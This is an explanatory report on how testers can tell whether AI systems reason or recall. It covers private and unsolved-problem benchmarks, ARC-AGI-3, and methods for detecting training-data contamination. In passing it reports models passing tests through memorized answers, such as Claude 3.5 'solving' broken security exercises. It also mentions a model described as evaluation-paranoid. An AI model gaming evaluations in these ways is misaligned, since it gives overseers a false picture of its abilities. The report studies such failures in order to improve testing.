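The match was less surprising than it first looked. *Sparks of original thought*, an online discussion, recounts a New Scientist article reporting that the team had already published a related paper in 2023, on how the elements steal tails from viruses, and had given it to the system. Penadés told the magazine that everything had been published, though in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

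The co-scientist still had to take one further step. In 2023 the researchers believed that an element could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell, but they later discovered that it could also pick up tails floating outside the cell. The co-scientist may have reached the right answer because it overlooked the supposed limit. Combining several papers in this way probably still counts as unaided reasoning, but few people would call it a decade's work done in two days.

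Penadés also said that the system's other four hypotheses made sense and that his team had never thought of one of them. That hypothesis is better evidence of originality than the match, since nobody could have passed it on to the system. But the team had to start new experiments to find out whether it was true.

A tester using recent results therefore has to check when each part of an answer first appeared, as well as when the whole answer did. The tester could ask a specialist who hasn't heard of the new result how close the older literature comes to it. The tester also needs a full record of what the system read. According to a feature in Nature, the co-scientist's agents search the internet and users can add papers, so the model's knowledge cutoff alone is a poor guide to what the system knew.

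### Private problems

A tester can avoid this race against publication by commissioning problems and keeping them secret. The most prominent example is FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems run by the research organization Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it has 338 problems, with 295 in Tiers 1–3 and the 43 hardest in Tier 4. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch has published twelve as samples and keeps the rest private. A model can reason at length and run code before submitting its answer, often a whole number or a formula, which a computer checks.

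The value of a private test depends on who has seen it. In early 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to all the questions and to all the solutions except those for 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record score on the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement. Most had believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

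The two organizations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. OpenAI may well have kept to it, but nobody outside the company can confirm that.

The problems that Epoch holds back allow a partial check. If a model had learned the solutions, it should do better on the problems OpenAI can see than on the others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* made this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model from early 2026:

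| Problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 solved | 42% of 53 solved |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 solved | 55% of 20 solved |

The gaps point in opposite directions, and Epoch found neither statistically significant. The comparison makes wholesale memorization unlikely, but it could easily miss a smaller advantage, because with only 53 problems held back in Tiers 1–3, the gap there would have to reach about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant. OpenAI also has the questions for all 290 private problems in those tiers, including those whose solutions it lacks, and a developer could in principle have similar questions written for training.

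Even if a problem is kept secret, someone may already have published a shortcut to its solution. In the same evaluation, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that had defeated every earlier model. It appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that Epoch allows web search in some tests because the problems aren't public. Search can matter a good deal. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that ChatGPT Agent, the only model in the comparison with a search tool, solved 14 problems that no other model solved. Finding the right old paper is a valuable research skill, but a tester who meant to measure whether a system can derive a solution has instead measured how well it searches the literature.

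Scores on Tier 4 have risen quickly. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13 percent in 2025, GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent, and OpenAI reports 98 percent for Astra, which would correspond to 40 of the 41 private problems. Between the last two results, in June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and the lower tiers, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. A model that correctly solved a problem with a faulty answer key would have lost the point, so part of the rise may come from more accurate marking. The errors probably went unnoticed partly because the problems were secret and few mathematicians could check them.

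Another way to keep problems private is to use each only once. In First Proof, mathematicians pose questions from their own research before publishing the answers. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten questions right in the second batch. The organizers don't have to guard the questions for years, but they need new ones for every round. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, took the opposite approach in November 2026, when it rebuilt its index so that developers can't train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

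### Problems nobody has solved

An unsolved problem should be even safer, since it has no solution to leak, but it is hard to know that nobody has solved it.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found papers, some decades old, in which other people had already solved the problems. Weil deleted his post. A month later, Bubeck and colleagues, including Weil, put the first part of their work on Erdős problems in a chapter on literature search and kept a separate chapter for new results.

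The search was useful because it found papers that Bloom had missed. But a test that relied on his list to identify unsolved problems would have wrongly credited GPT-5 with ten discoveries. A tester can reduce this risk by having a model with web search look for existing solutions before the test and again after any success.

Bloom later helped to build a more careful test from the same catalogue. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* counts 1,217 problems on his site, of which 652 remain unsolved. Bloom chose 68 of these for their mathematical interest and difficulty, all of them open as of August 2026. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Every model gets the same problems and a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 percent.

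The same model solves almost every problem in FrontierMath's top tier but almost none on Bloom's list. Both tests contain very hard mathematics, but somebody had solved the FrontierMath problems before the test, whereas the Erdős problems were unsolved and Bloom picked difficult ones. Astra's score of 3 percent on his list is therefore no evidence that it falls short of human ability.

The fixed list also prevents a company from choosing which results to show. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that they fall into 372 families and that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. If each family counts as one problem, the success rate is roughly 9 percent. That would still be an extraordinary result, but a reader who saw only the successes could not work out the rate. OpenAI has already withdrawn three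 manuscripts that lacked Lean proofs.

OpenAI says that nearly every paper in its release of math results came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. A computer can check whether a Lean proof is correct, but not how much help the model had in finding it. The release also makes these problems unreliable as unseen test material for later models, since their training data may include the solutions.

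### Learning from one grammar book

Some tests use material that few people have ever written about. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues had models translate between English and Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The models received a linguist's grammar of the language, a word list and a small set of translated sentences. For comparison, one person learned Kalamang from the same materials. The researchers scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters it shared with a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, compared with the person's 51.6 and 57.0.

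The person's lead lasted only until 2024, when Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 model, which could take in the whole grammar at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person had. The test then became a common way to show that a model can use very long documents, and Meta reported Kalamang scores for Llama 4 in April 2025.

In work presented in 2025, Seth Aycock and colleagues found that almost all of the benefit the models got from the book came from its translated example sentences, and very little from its explanations of grammar. A small conventional translation program trained on the examples did about as well. The models had learned something new from the book, but not by reading the rules and applying them, as a student might. The book is also less reliable as a test of later models, which may have read it in training because it is free to download.

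Later tests have relied less on obscure languages. LingOly-TOO, from 2025, takes puzzles from linguistics competitions and changes the spelling of the words while preserving the rules. A model that knows the language then has trouble recognizing it, and scores fell as a result. But the puzzles still come with written clues, and they all look like linguistics puzzles.

### Games without instructions

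In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a player had to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games that come with no instructions or hints. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes it as the first major change of format since 2019, because the player now has to act.

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then carry out a plan. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

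The designers tried to keep out anything a player could know from elsewhere. Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether a program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. They also simulated random play to make sure players couldn't get through the later levels by luck.

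The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 secret, in two sets of 55. The hidden games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics from the public ones. One hidden set, which the foundation calls "semi-private", is for commercial models. These run on their owners' servers, so every test sends the games to the model's owner. The foundation guards the other set more tightly and uses it for a competition in which the entries run without a network connection. In that competition, the system described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) scored 16.53 percent. A model like Astra therefore can't play the most secure games unless its owner hands over a copy of the model.

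Scoring depends on the number of actions. Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions, and the human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. If people needed h actions and the system needed a, the system's score for the level is

S = (h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above 1 for systems that beat people. A system that takes twice as many actions gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the last is worth five times as much as the first. This penalizes a system that presses every key until something works.

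The foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, but it kept a game if at least two of the ten people solved every level, so a typical person might fail quite a few. The human baseline leaves out anyone who didn't finish a level, which makes it harder to match. On the other hand, only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves, while the people had about 20 minutes per game and no scratchpad.

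When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. By September Astra had scored 99.9 percent in the more favourable of its two harnesses. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has grasped the rules, it generally uses about as few actions as people do. It had expected AI systems to go on needing more, even after they learned to finish the games. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

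### Practising for the format

The hidden games are new to Astra, but it may have trained on games of the same kind. The hidden puzzles in earlier versions of ARC-AGI were also new, so a model couldn't pass by remembering answers. But a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, almost any new puzzle resembles one the model has practised.

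*ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this had happened with leading models, whether or not anyone intended it. It cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the testers presented the puzzles as grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, the colour code that ARC puzzles use. Its training data must have included a good deal of ARC material, so the test can't be treated as new to the model, though this doesn't show how much the exposure raised its score.

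Training for a specific test can raise even a small model's score. Nvidia's team won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition with 24 percent, using a model with only 4 billion parameters. The team trained it on artificial puzzles they had generated, then trained it further during the test. The rules allowed this, but nobody would call the result AGI.

Preparation can also help a lot on one game and not at all on another. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for Claude Opus 4.6 while working with a few of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. On a variant of another game, the harness raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 percent, but on a third game the model scored 0 with or without it. For this reason, the foundation's official ranking excludes scores on public games and tries to leave out specially prepared systems. The foundation can refuse a harness, although it has no way to see what a company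 did in training.

Astra's developers had time to prepare for these games, because the foundation released three as a preview in July 2025, nine months before Astra's knowledge cutoff. Nothing public shows that OpenAI trained on imitations of them, and the hidden games differ from the public ones, which makes narrow practice less useful. Still, Astra may have seen this kind of game before, while the people in the human baseline had not. Astra's score shows that it can learn unfamiliar games of this type very efficiently. To find out whether it learns as efficiently in general, a tester would need a quite different task, such as one based on sounds or the customs of an invented society.

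### Cost, shelf life and generality

None of these materials is best on every count, and the table compares them from the point of view of someone testing for AGI.

| Material | Cost | Shelf life | Closeness to general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results after the cutoff | low for each result, but an expert must grade it | until a later model trains on the paper | real research, usually in one narrow field |
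| Private problems | high, since experts must write and check them | years if the secret holds and models don't reach the top | specialist skill that few people have |
| Unsolved problems | low to collect, high to check without Lean | until somebody publishes a solution | beyond nearly all people |
| Little-documented languages | moderate, if a linguist has already written the grammar | until the grammar enters training data | learning from a text, in one kind of task |
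| Invented games | high, since designers must build them and people must try them | until developers practise for the format or models reach the top | learning from experience, in one kind of task |

The 486 people who tested ARC-AGI-3 each received $115 or more, so their fees alone came to at least $55,000. The designers built 414 candidate games to end up with 135. Astra's best run on the 55 semi-private games cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game, compared with about $13 for a person's attempt. By contrast, Bubeck needed only one paper and an afternoon, because he already knew the field.

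New tests now stay difficult for less time. The first ARC-AGI remained a serious challenge from 2019 to 2024, while scores on the third rose from below 1 percent to nearly 100 percent in less than six months. A result that is new to one model may no longer be new to the next, and new models arrive quickly. By early December 2026, thezvi's *AI #197* already described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model.

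Invented tasks are the best material for a test of AGI, because ordinary people can do them and everyone starts without the answer. Recent or unsolved research problems are better for checking a claim that a system can make discoveries. The main weakness of invented tasks is that developers get to know the format, and publishing sample games a year in advance makes this worse. A tester who can create only one new format would do better to keep it secret until the day of the test, try it out on people who have agreed not to describe it, and run all the competing models in the same week.

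## Looking for leaks in the training data

A tester who has found or commissioned new material still has to check that it never got into the model's training data. How much a check can prove depends on the tester's access to the model and its training data. A few developers publish all their training data, so anyone can search it. Others release only the model, but a tester can still use it to measure the probability it assigns to any text. The leading models of 2026 mostly run on their owners' servers, where outsiders can see little more than the answers.

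### Searching the data

The usual search looks for sequences of words that a test item and the training data have in common. OpenAI used sequences of 13 words for GPT-3 in 2020, and researchers still use that length. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool for searching internet-sized collections, which cuts each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and computes

η = (strings that occur somewhere in the data) / (all strings in the item).

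An item counts as clean if η is below 20 percent, dirty if it is 80 percent or more, and suspicious in between.

In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) searched the published training data of OLMo 2, a fully open model, for US Federal Reserve documents. The latest match was from 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. A tester who relied on the stated cutoff would have assumed the model had read another year of these documents.

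Matching also raises false alarms. A reading test may quote a Wikipedia paragraph that a model has read without ever seeing the question. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) matched sequences as short as six tokens to catch more leaks, even though this raises more false alarms.

*Infini-gram mini* searches for the questions rather than the answers, because an answer may be a single number that occurs everywhere. But in an Einstein test the answer is what must not leak, and it may appear nowhere near the question. For example, a search for the tester's questions would miss a sentence in an astronomy textbook that gives the bending of starlight as 1.75 arcseconds, because the sentence shares no long sequence with anything the tester has written.

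The bigger weakness of matching is that it detects only shared wording. A paraphrase can avoid every 13-word match, and a translation nearly always will. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that matching can also miss fragments of solutions. An answer may also be spread across several documents, none of which looks suspicious. Most of Penadés's hypothesis about bacterial viruses had appeared in print in separate pieces, but a search for its final wording would have found nothing.

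Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues measured how much the standard filters miss in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They looked for training texts that pose the same problem as a test item in other words, or supply the idea needed to solve it. They searched all the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, and 1 percent of its pre-training data. A program turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a language model then judged the closest pairs of training texts and test items.

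The researchers found at least one such duplicate for 76 percent of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. A filter that matches 13-word sequences would have removed 6.1 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1 percent of the MBPP ones. No filter they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of either set of duplicates.

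Such duplicates can raise scores even on questions that have no duplicate. The researchers trained models on data in which about four items in 10,000 were reworded problems from one half of MuSR, a reasoning test. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. Olmo 3's score on a related test stayed flat after heavier training on duplicates, which suggests the model had learned the style of MuSR rather than how to reason better. But Olmo 3 scores close to chance on the related test, so that test might have missed a real improvement.

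The same search found that at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the data for a late stage of Olmo 3's training, although the developers had run a filter against leaks. They have since fixed the error, which outsiders could find only because the data were public.

### Marked files

Test designers can make their files easier to find by adding a canary string, a long random code that occurs nowhere else. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains that every task in BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022, contains one. Developers can search for the code and drop every document that contains it. If they don't, a tester can ask the finished model for the code. BIG-bench's code has 32 hexadecimal digits, too many to guess, so a model that produces it without looking it up almost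 certainly saw it in training.

Several models have produced the canary string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a forum post, lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. An earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, concludes that Google probably trained on a broad range of tests. The string alone doesn't establish this, because it also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation, and other test designers have copied it into their own files. A model that can produce the string was trained on at least one document containing it, but that document may not have included any test questions.

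According to the first post, Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter by canary string. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google instead removes any text containing benchmark questions, whether or not the string is present. This should catch a forum thread that quotes a question without the string, but not a benchmark missing from Google's list. A developer would do best to use both filters, as the commenter also recommends.

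If a model doesn't produce the code, that proves much less. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canary strings depend on the developer's good faith, since a developer who wants a higher score can delete the code and keep the questions. Even if the code stays in the data, it may leave no trace in the model. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), researchers planted secrets in training examples and found that a secret that appeared a few times near the end of training could leave a stronger trace than one that appeared far more often earlier. Einstein's papers also contain no canary strings, so this method can't protect the sources that matter most in an Einstein test.

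### Membership inference

If testers can read a model's probabilities, they may be able to detect a leak even when the text is unmarked. Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training texts, so an unusually high probability suggests that the text was among them.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score called Min-K%, which uses only the most surprising tokens. Let E be the k percent of tokens in a text to which the model gives the lowest probabilities, and let |E| be their number. Then

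Min-K% = (1/|E|) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), with the sum over the tokens xᵢ in E.

They set k to 20, so a ten-token text is scored on its two least likely tokens. If the model gave those tokens probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01, the score is (−3.0 − 4.6)/2 = −3.8. If it gave them 0.5 and 0.2, the score is about −1.15. The higher score suggests that the model has seen the text, since even the least likely tokens were fairly easy to predict.

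The method's average AUC was 0.72. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But the seen texts were Wikipedia articles from before 2017, and the unseen ones were articles about events from 2023 onwards, so a method could score well just by telling old articles from new ones. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a classifier that only counted words, without using the model. It caught 94.7 percent of the seen articles while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the unseen ones, far better than any published method had done.

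Wang and colleagues then removed this shortcut. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on public data in a known random order. Texts from before and after a given point in training therefore differ only in whether the model had been trained on them by then. On these texts, Min-K% had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.50. None of the six methods did significantly better than chance on any of the models, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters. Stronger methods exist, but they require training many comparison models from scratch, which few testers can afford.

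*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is a little more encouraging. The researchers matched seen and unseen texts by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality, and the best of 18 methods reached an AUC of 0.68. Min-K% reached 0.66 overall but only 0.57 on pre-training text, while curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect. When they deliberately mismatched the two sets, some AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42.

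Arunkumar and colleagues found that Min-K% sorted the Federal Reserve's documents by period and type. Among documents of one type from a single year, however, it couldn't separate those in OLMo 2's training data from the rest. This is a serious problem for anyone checking a historical cutoff, because texts from before and after the cutoff always differ in date.

Researchers still use Min-K% to argue that a test is new to a model. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) does so for its own test questions. In the rule printed there, a high score is a sign that the model hasn't seen the text, which is the reverse of the original method.

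### The ordering test

Weak signals from single texts can add up over a whole dataset. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, relied on the order of questions in many tests being arbitrary. A model trained on the test file several times may have partly memorized which question follows which. Without exposure to the file, a model should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders.

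The tester measures the log-probability of the whole file in its published order, then does the same for m random shuffles. If b of the shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, then

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

Suppose the tester makes 99 shuffles and the published order has a log-probability of −5,210. Two shuffled versions score higher, at −5,204 and −5,208, and the other 97 score lower. The published order ranks third out of 100, so p = 3/100 = 0.03. If the model had never seen the file, the published order would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it would rank in the top three 3 percent of the time. If no shuffle had scored higher, p would be 0.01, the lowest value that 99 shuffles can give.

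To reach lower p-values without millions of shuffles, Oren and colleagues split the file into sections. They compare the published order of each section with the average of its shuffles, then test whether the average difference is above zero. They tried this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, after planting ten test sets in its training data. For the three sets they had planted once, the p-values lay between 0.16 and 0.48, so the method did not detect them. For the sets with ten or more copies, every p-value was below one in ten billion. In further trials, detection became reliable at around four copies.

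A very low p-value is the strongest evidence of a leak available without access to the training data, but only if the questions were published in random order, not sorted by subject or difficulty. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the files in MMLU, a popular knowledge test, were not in random order.

Running many checks also produces flukes. Oren and colleagues ran 38 checks on existing models, and the lowest p-value was 0.001. If none of the files had leaked, 38 independent checks would still produce at least one value that low about 4 percent of the time (1 − 0.999³⁸). *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later used 0.001 as its threshold and flagged several multilingual test sets in versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral.

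This test wouldn't detect a leak if the developer had shuffled or reworded the questions before training. It also can't show whether a model was trained on a particular physics paper, because a paper's paragraphs have a natural order that any good model would rate as more probable than a shuffled one.

### Working from answers alone

Many commercial models return only text, so the simplest check is to give the model the first half of a test item and see whether it can supply the rest. If it reproduces a long and arbitrary passage word for word, it was almost certainly trained on it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) turns this into a score by counting the word sequences that the model's text shares with the original. A model that has learned the answer but not the wording will score low.

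A correct answer can sometimes show that a model memorized it. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) cites a finding by the research group Transluce that Claude 3.5 could "solve" broken security exercises by giving memorized answers. It also reports that OpenAI had found no contamination in GPT-4's results on Codeforces problems, but an outside user then found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

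A drop that sharp is strong evidence of a leak, but a steady score is ambiguous. *Test of Time* (2025) compared eight models on mathematics and physics questions from a span of 26 months and found no drop in scores after the models' training cutoffs. Perhaps nothing had leaked, but the later questions may have been easier, or the questions may have differed so much from their sources that having read the sources didn't help.

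Asking a model where its knowledge ends doesn't help much. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that models can't reliably judge which of the facts they know date from after a given day. Questions about particular events work better. For example, a question about the American president in 1936 exposed the leak in talkie.

The tester then needs to know how well a model would do by guessing. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether the US economy had grown by more than 2 percent in that quarter. Some models that couldn't have known the outcomes still reached an AUC of about 0.64, because their guesses happened to follow good and bad periods. Six of seven modern models did significantly better than a baseline that always used a model trained on earlier text.

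To check a model with a 1911 cutoff in this way, a tester could ask it several hundred questions, each with two possible answers, about events between 1912 and 1930, and ask the same questions of an otherwise similar model whose training texts end in 1900. If the first model scored higher, the tester would have reason to search its training data for texts from after 1911, although some of the gap could come from its knowledge of 1901 to 1911.

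### What a clean result is worth

All these methods are better at revealing a leak than at ruling one out. Take an AUC of 0.68, the best in *OLMo-Detect*, and suppose that the scores of seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width. If the tester accepts false alarms on 5 percent of unseen texts, the method catches only about 16 percent of the seen ones. A tester who began by thinking it equally likely that the model had or hadn't seen a text should hardly change that view after a negative result. The probability that the model has seen it is still

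0.84 / (0.84 + 0.95) = 47 percent.

With a closed model, the tester may be unable to run even this check. The developer may also have trained the model not to recite long passages, which hides the most obvious sign of a leak without removing the leaked knowledge.

Published descriptions of training data are too general to show whether a particular physics problem was included. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a point for disclosing how it acquires data. The disclosure lists public web pages, data from third parties and contractors, conversations from users who opted in, and data the company generated itself. In its summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic says its cleaning and filtering methods included "deduplication and classification".

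Not every undetected leak matters, though. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment in which benchmark questions appeared four times during a model's training. The more training the model had in total, the less those questions affected its scores.

### Leaks that pass between models

A model can also pick up test material from another model. Developers often train one model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher, a method called distillation. If the teacher's training data included a test, it may generate practice problems very similar to the real ones. The wording is new, so searching the student's data for the original questions will probably find little.

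In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) report a much stranger route for leaks. They trained teacher models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, including the questions they later used as the test. The teachers then generated only sequences of numbers, and the researchers trained student models to imitate these. The students' GPQA scores rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points.

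The control experiment makes this less striking. The smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 26.3 percent before this training. Training on number sequences from a teacher that had not trained on GPQA raised its score to 28.3 percent, and training on those from the contaminated teacher raised it to 29.8 percent. The difference between the two is three questions out of 198. When the teachers answered everyday instructions instead of writing numbers, the difference was ten questions, which is more convincing.

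On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, training a student model on its teacher's number sequences made a difference of 8.9 points. But that teacher had trained only on the practice questions, so its student had acquired a skill rather than leaked answers. Every student came from the same model family as its teacher, and earlier research found that traits pass through number sequences only between models that share a base model.

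The ordinary route, through practice problems, is probably the greater danger for a test of AGI. It also makes training cutoffs less reliable. If a student model's documents end in 2025 but its teacher's run to 2026, the student can learn things from 2026. A tester therefore needs to know the latest cutoff among all the models that wrote or graded the training data.

### What developers could disclose

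*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* proposes that developers publish, next to each test score, how much of the test is in the training data. To support a claim of AGI, such a report should cover every stage of training, because the ZebraLogic puzzles were found in a late stage. It should also cover synthetic data and name the models that generated it.

Wang and colleagues ask developers to release intermediate versions of their models and the order of their training data. They also want developers to remove duplicates from the whole collection, then set aside a random part of it before training. Auditors would then have texts that were not used in training but closely match those that were, and could measure how well a detection method works on that model.

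A developer that won't publish its training data could still let an auditor search it. The auditor would bring the questions, the answers and some paraphrases, search for text with similar wording or meaning, and publish the method and the number of matches. But the developer might learn the secret questions, and the auditor might learn what is in a valuable dataset.

Google has tested a technical solution to a similar problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a test of a Gemini model in a sealed computing environment, where the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the questions. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the questions came from a private safety benchmark and a set about harmful content in Singapore. The arrangement keeps those questions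 out of future training data but doesn't show what Gemini was already trained on.

The same kind of environment could hold the training data and the auditor's search program, and release only the number of matches. The auditor would also need evidence that the developer had trained the model on this data. The developer could provide some evidence by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each dataset before training and saving copies of the model during training. The auditor could then choose a short stretch of training at random, repeat it from the saved copy at its start, and check that the result closely matches the next saved copy.

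## Telling reasoning from recall

Few developers allow an audit of that kind, so a tester usually has to judge from a model's behaviour whether it worked out an answer or remembered it. Membership inference helps little, because a model may have learned the answer from a text that the tester has never seen. The tester can instead change the question so that a remembered answer should fail but reasoning should still work, and measure how much worse the model does.

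### Hiding the names

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tried this with scientific theories. The researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI pairs of rival theories and asked which of the two was a reinterpretation, meaning a theory that makes the same predictions with less structure. Einstein's removal of Lorentz's ether is the standard example. Two other pairs came from history. One set quasicrystals, which have a symmetry impossible in ordinary crystals, against Linus Pauling's view that they were ordinary crystals grown together. The other set dark energy against dust that dims distant supernovae. The researchers constructed two more pairs as controls.

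The researchers gave the model each pair of theories first with the real names, then with every name replaced by an arbitrary one, and finally with the statistics on how well each theory fits the data also removed. They ran each pair 12 times in each condition and randomized the order of the two theories, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| Rival theories | Real names | Disguised | Disguised, no fit statistics |
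|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity and Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals and twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy and grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two constructed controls | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model's score fell from 87 percent to roughly chance when the names were disguised. The researchers conclude that on these five episodes it behaved as though it were recalling rather than judging, and they don't claim that this holds more widely. Five episodes is a very small sample. The researchers calculate that guessing would produce a score like the one with real names about 5 times in a billion, but 12 runs of the same question can't be counted as independent questions. Their p-value for the difference between the named and disguised conditions is 0.03, a much weaker result.

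Relativity is the exception, and it is the most important case for an Einstein test. The model always got it right because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognizable whatever the symbols are called, so a tester can't hide a famous theory's algebra by renaming its terms.

Disguising a question can also remove knowledge the task requires, which is a serious objection to the whole method. Anyone who knows that dust absorbs light can reason about whether dust explains faint supernovae. A good physicist told only that entity Q reduces quantity W can't use that knowledge, and might have to guess too.

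The controls strengthen this objection. The model's score on them fell from 83 percent to 25, while its combined score on the quasicrystal and dark energy episodes fell less, from 83 percent to 46. If the researchers invented the controls, the model had no history to remember, so recall can't easily explain why its score on them fell. Perhaps the names in the controls hinted at the answer, or perhaps the model needed them to understand what the theories said. The experiment shows that the model depended on names, but not that it used them to recall who had won.

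A tester can check whether a disguised question is fair by giving it to specialists. If their scores also drop to 50 percent, the question is unfair. Replacing the real names with invented ones that still mean something, and defining each one, would also help.

### Making the remembered answer wrong

Testers can also alter a well-known question just enough to make the usual answer wrong. In the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, for instance, they could make the boat big enough for all of them. A model that still lists seven crossings is reciting the answer to the original puzzle.

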